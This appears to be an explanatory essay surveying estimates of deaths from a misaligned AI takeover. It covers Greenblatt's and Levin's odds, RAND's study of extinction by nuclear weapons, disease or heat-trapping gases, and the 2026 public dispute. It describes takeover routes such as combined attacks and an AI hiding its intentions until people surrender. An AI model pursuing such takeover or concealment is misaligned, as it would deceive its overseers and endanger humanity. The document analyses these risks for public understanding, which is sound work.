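All the published figures are personal judgements about an event with no precedent. Greenblatt's first estimates, given under Soares's post, implied a one-in-three chance of extinction if a misaligned AI took over. He later lowered them to a 40% chance that more than half of all people would die and a 20% chance that more than 99% would.

Greenblatt's fuller estimate in 2025 separated the causes of death. He thought it 85% likely that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and 80% likely that a slight motive would be enough. Multiplying these gives 68%, so people would survive the AI's industrial expansion in roughly 70% of takeovers. After allowing for AI systems that care more than slightly or don't want to expand quickly, he estimated a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of people, including a 15% chance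 that it would kill everyone.

If expansion did not kill everyone, Greenblatt expected the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. He added a 4% chance that an AI would cause extinction because killing people was one of its goals. Altogether, he put the chance of extinction at about 25% and the average death toll at about half of humanity. That average combines cases in which everyone dies with cases in which hardly anyone does, so half of humanity is not necessarily the most likely toll.

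These figures depend on what counts as death. Greenblatt counted changing someone's brain so drastically, without their consent, that they became a different person. He did not count scanning people's brains and running the copies on computers, if the people agreed to it or would accept it on reflection. Someone who regards a copy as a different person would get a higher figure from the same predictions.

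In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt later became somewhat more pessimistic. He gave only about a 35% chance that an AI would itself care enough about people to spend one part in ten billion of its resources on them. He had more hope that someone else would compensate the AI for keeping people alive, for instance aliens it might meet. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of all people to about 35%, and put the chance of something like extinction at about 25%.

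Another commenter doubted that payment would save people in any form they would want. Some buyers might prefer humanity frozen in its original state, and stored copies would be easier to sell to many buyers than a living planet.

A third objection was that caring a little about something doesn't mean spending a little on it. The commenter who made it would pay $5 for peaches and five cents for apples, but wouldn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples, because they could buy more peaches instead. An AI that delayed by a month would lose roughly a third of a galaxy, which might contain billions of stars. That is a small share of the universe, but the AI could do a great deal with it, and might prefer to.

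Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI accepts a small loss to avoid killing someone. Most people wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy, even if they could do a lot of good with it. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model behaves like the peach buyer, but an AI with goals about its own conduct might behave as Greenblatt suggests. Human survival may therefore depend more on what kind of caring an AI has than on how much it cares.

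Levin (2026), in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either very few deaths or nearly total ones. His overall estimate, which covers futures with no takeover too, has three parts:

- a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people
- an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%
- a 29% chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions

Levin argues that people would fight back as the oceans boiled, and that either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. Defences also tend to hold until they suddenly fail, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals and death rates jump. He compares this all-or-nothing pattern with fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board, while few kill around half the passengers.

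The comparison with aircraft is weak, because the passengers all go through the same crash. Populations spread over a continent often suffer intermediate losses, as when the Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people. Levin's argument about resistance is better, since an AI that had killed billions would have little reason to trust the survivors.

Levin says his figures imply an average death toll of about 89% from a takeover. He seems to reach this by treating takeovers as exactly the outcomes that kill more than 1% of people. If takeovers that killed hardly anyone added another 10 percentage points of probability, the average toll would fall to about 70%. Much of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt may come from how likely each thinks such nearly bloodless takeovers are.

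### Could anything kill everyone?

In 2025 the research organisation RAND published a study of whether an AI that tried to exterminate humanity could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team hypothesised that there was no scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this by examining scenarios involving nuclear weapons, disease and climate change.

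They found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to kill everyone. Nine countries hold just over 12,000 warheads, which are too few to hit everyone or to contaminate all the world's farmland. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did. The war would be catastrophic, but some people would probably live through the cold years that followed.

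Disease was a more serious possibility. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged that a combination of germs could probably kill nearly everyone infected. Infecting everyone would be difficult because some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, and others, on remote islands or at Antarctic bases, are already isolated. An AI would have to send machines to find them. But by then most of the workers who keep its power stations running would be dead, so it would need an industry that could run without human workers.

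RAND also considered combined attacks. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, RAND's report says a less lethal germ might be enough if nuclear weapons then destroyed the remaining population centres. This would still leave people in small, scattered groups, which are poor targets for nuclear weapons.

Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide, tonne for tonne, and stay in the air for centuries or longer. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them would leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

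That amount seems too low. Sulphur hexafluoride is one of the most powerful of these gases, and 300 million tonnes of it would trap about 6.6 watts per square metre. At one degree of warming for every 1.3 watts, the planet would eventually warm by about 5 degrees, which would cause terrible famines but leave plenty of cool land. Making even Antarctica too hot would probably take well over a billion tonnes. The world now releases about 9,000 tonnes of the gas a year, so making enough in secret would require hiding a huge industry.

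Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail to exterminate people unless it had all of the following:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running after people were gone

### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, objected that an AI would not need to kill everyone in one attack. Conquerors rarely take power that way. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of some nine million people, surrendered after a German air raid on Rotterdam killed about 1,150. An AI that had taken control could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

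The German occupation also shows how much easier killing becomes after a surrender. The occupiers murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews, with the help of the existing civil service and its population records. But the Dutch surrendered because most expected to survive the occupation. Levin argues that people who expected an AI to kill them all would have less reason to surrender. To get them to surrender, the AI would therefore have to hide its intentions or not yet have formed them.

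One reader complained that the Observatory gave no example of a method that RAND had missed. The growth of a machine industry is one, because it could make the Earth uninhabitable. Suppose that waste heat had already warmed the planet by 10 degrees and driven the survivors to Antarctica and northern Siberia. By the same rule of one degree for every 1.3 watts, two more doublings of the industry would bring the warming to about 40 degrees and leave the survivors nowhere to go. The AI would still need to control the industry and run it without human help, but it would not need extinction as a goal. Once it was strong enough to ignore protests, it would not need to hide anything either.

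A permanent loss of habitat also prevents recovery. If a disease left 800,000 survivors, they would still have the world's farmland, and at 1% growth a year their population would return to eight billion in about 900 years. If machines instead took all but a ten-thousandth of the cropland, what remained would also feed about 800,000 people, but their numbers could not grow while the machines stayed.

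A population that small would remain in danger. RAND's report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* warns that survivors of one catastrophe would be "far more vulnerable to the next" (quoted in The Sociable). *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, adds that some natural disasters in the distant past might have wiped out humanity if they had happened today. A confined population with a 0.1% chance of dying out each year would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, though a recovering population would become safer as it spread.

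### A small share for a small population

An AI that wanted the human species to continue could achieve that by keeping very few people alive. People saved the European bison from extinction with only a handful of animals. At 0.2 hectares each, 10,000 people could grow their food on 20 square kilometres, about a third of the area of Manhattan. Humanity would then survive, even though more than 99.999% of people could have died. If an AI cared slightly about humanity, that would therefore be good evidence against extinction but much weaker evidence against mass death.

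An AI that cared about individual people would preserve them, but it might not preserve the places where they live. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter. He guesses that preserving the whole Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, while keeping people only as computer copies might take about a trillionth. Both amounts are trivial to an AI that can wait, but one racing a rival might choose the shelter or the copies because they would delay it less.

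Extinction could also happen without any killing. An AI might let everyone live out a normal life but prevent them from having children, and the last person would die about a century later. Greenblatt left this case out of his first estimates because the AI would not have killed anyone.

Survivors might also be much better off than animals in a zoo. Soares thought it unlikely that people would survive but remain confined to the solar system with primitive technology. One commenter replied that people with only a small share of the universe could still travel and use advanced machines, because allowing this would also take very little of the AI's resources. People might then live in greater comfort than anyone does today, though they would depend on the AI's continued goodwill.

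### The dispute of September 2026

Human extinction from AI became a mainstream news story in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly agreed. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had previously faced little public criticism of this kind from its own researchers.

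Some people thought Hubinger's statement was a blunder, while others saw it as marketing, since the company was about to sell shares to the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out that leading figures in the field had given similar odds for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20%, but Axios reported that he has also said anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear one.

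Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to worry that humanity might be gone within five years. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thought Coxon was a good witness to what people inside the companies believe, but considered some of his claims speculative or outside his expertise. The distinction is fair, because engineers' sincere fear shows that they aren't simply advertising, but not that they are right. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, went further, calling extinction a story the AI industry has imposed on the public. In October the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander were still arguing about the danger in open letters, including Alexander's (2026) *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

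In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) complained that people who predict extinction never explain how it would happen. *AI 2027* and the story of Sable both explain it, though both contain doubtful steps. Hamiel also wrote that RAND had found no evidence that AI could cause extinction, but RAND's researchers called disease a plausible threat and heat-trapping gases a true one, though they questioned how much AI would add to the danger from the gases. Hamiel was more justified in objecting to a survey graph that combined extinction and disempowerment.

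The published odds also cover different events. Hubinger's figure is the overall chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, while Greenblatt's 25% is the chance of extinction if an AI has already taken over. If extinction could come only through a takeover, anyone who accepted both figures would have to put the chance of a takeover within ten years at 40% or more. Levin's figures imply a chance of about 78% that a takeover ends in extinction or a tiny remnant. If that replaced Greenblatt's 25%, a 13% chance of takeover would be enough to match Hubinger's figure.
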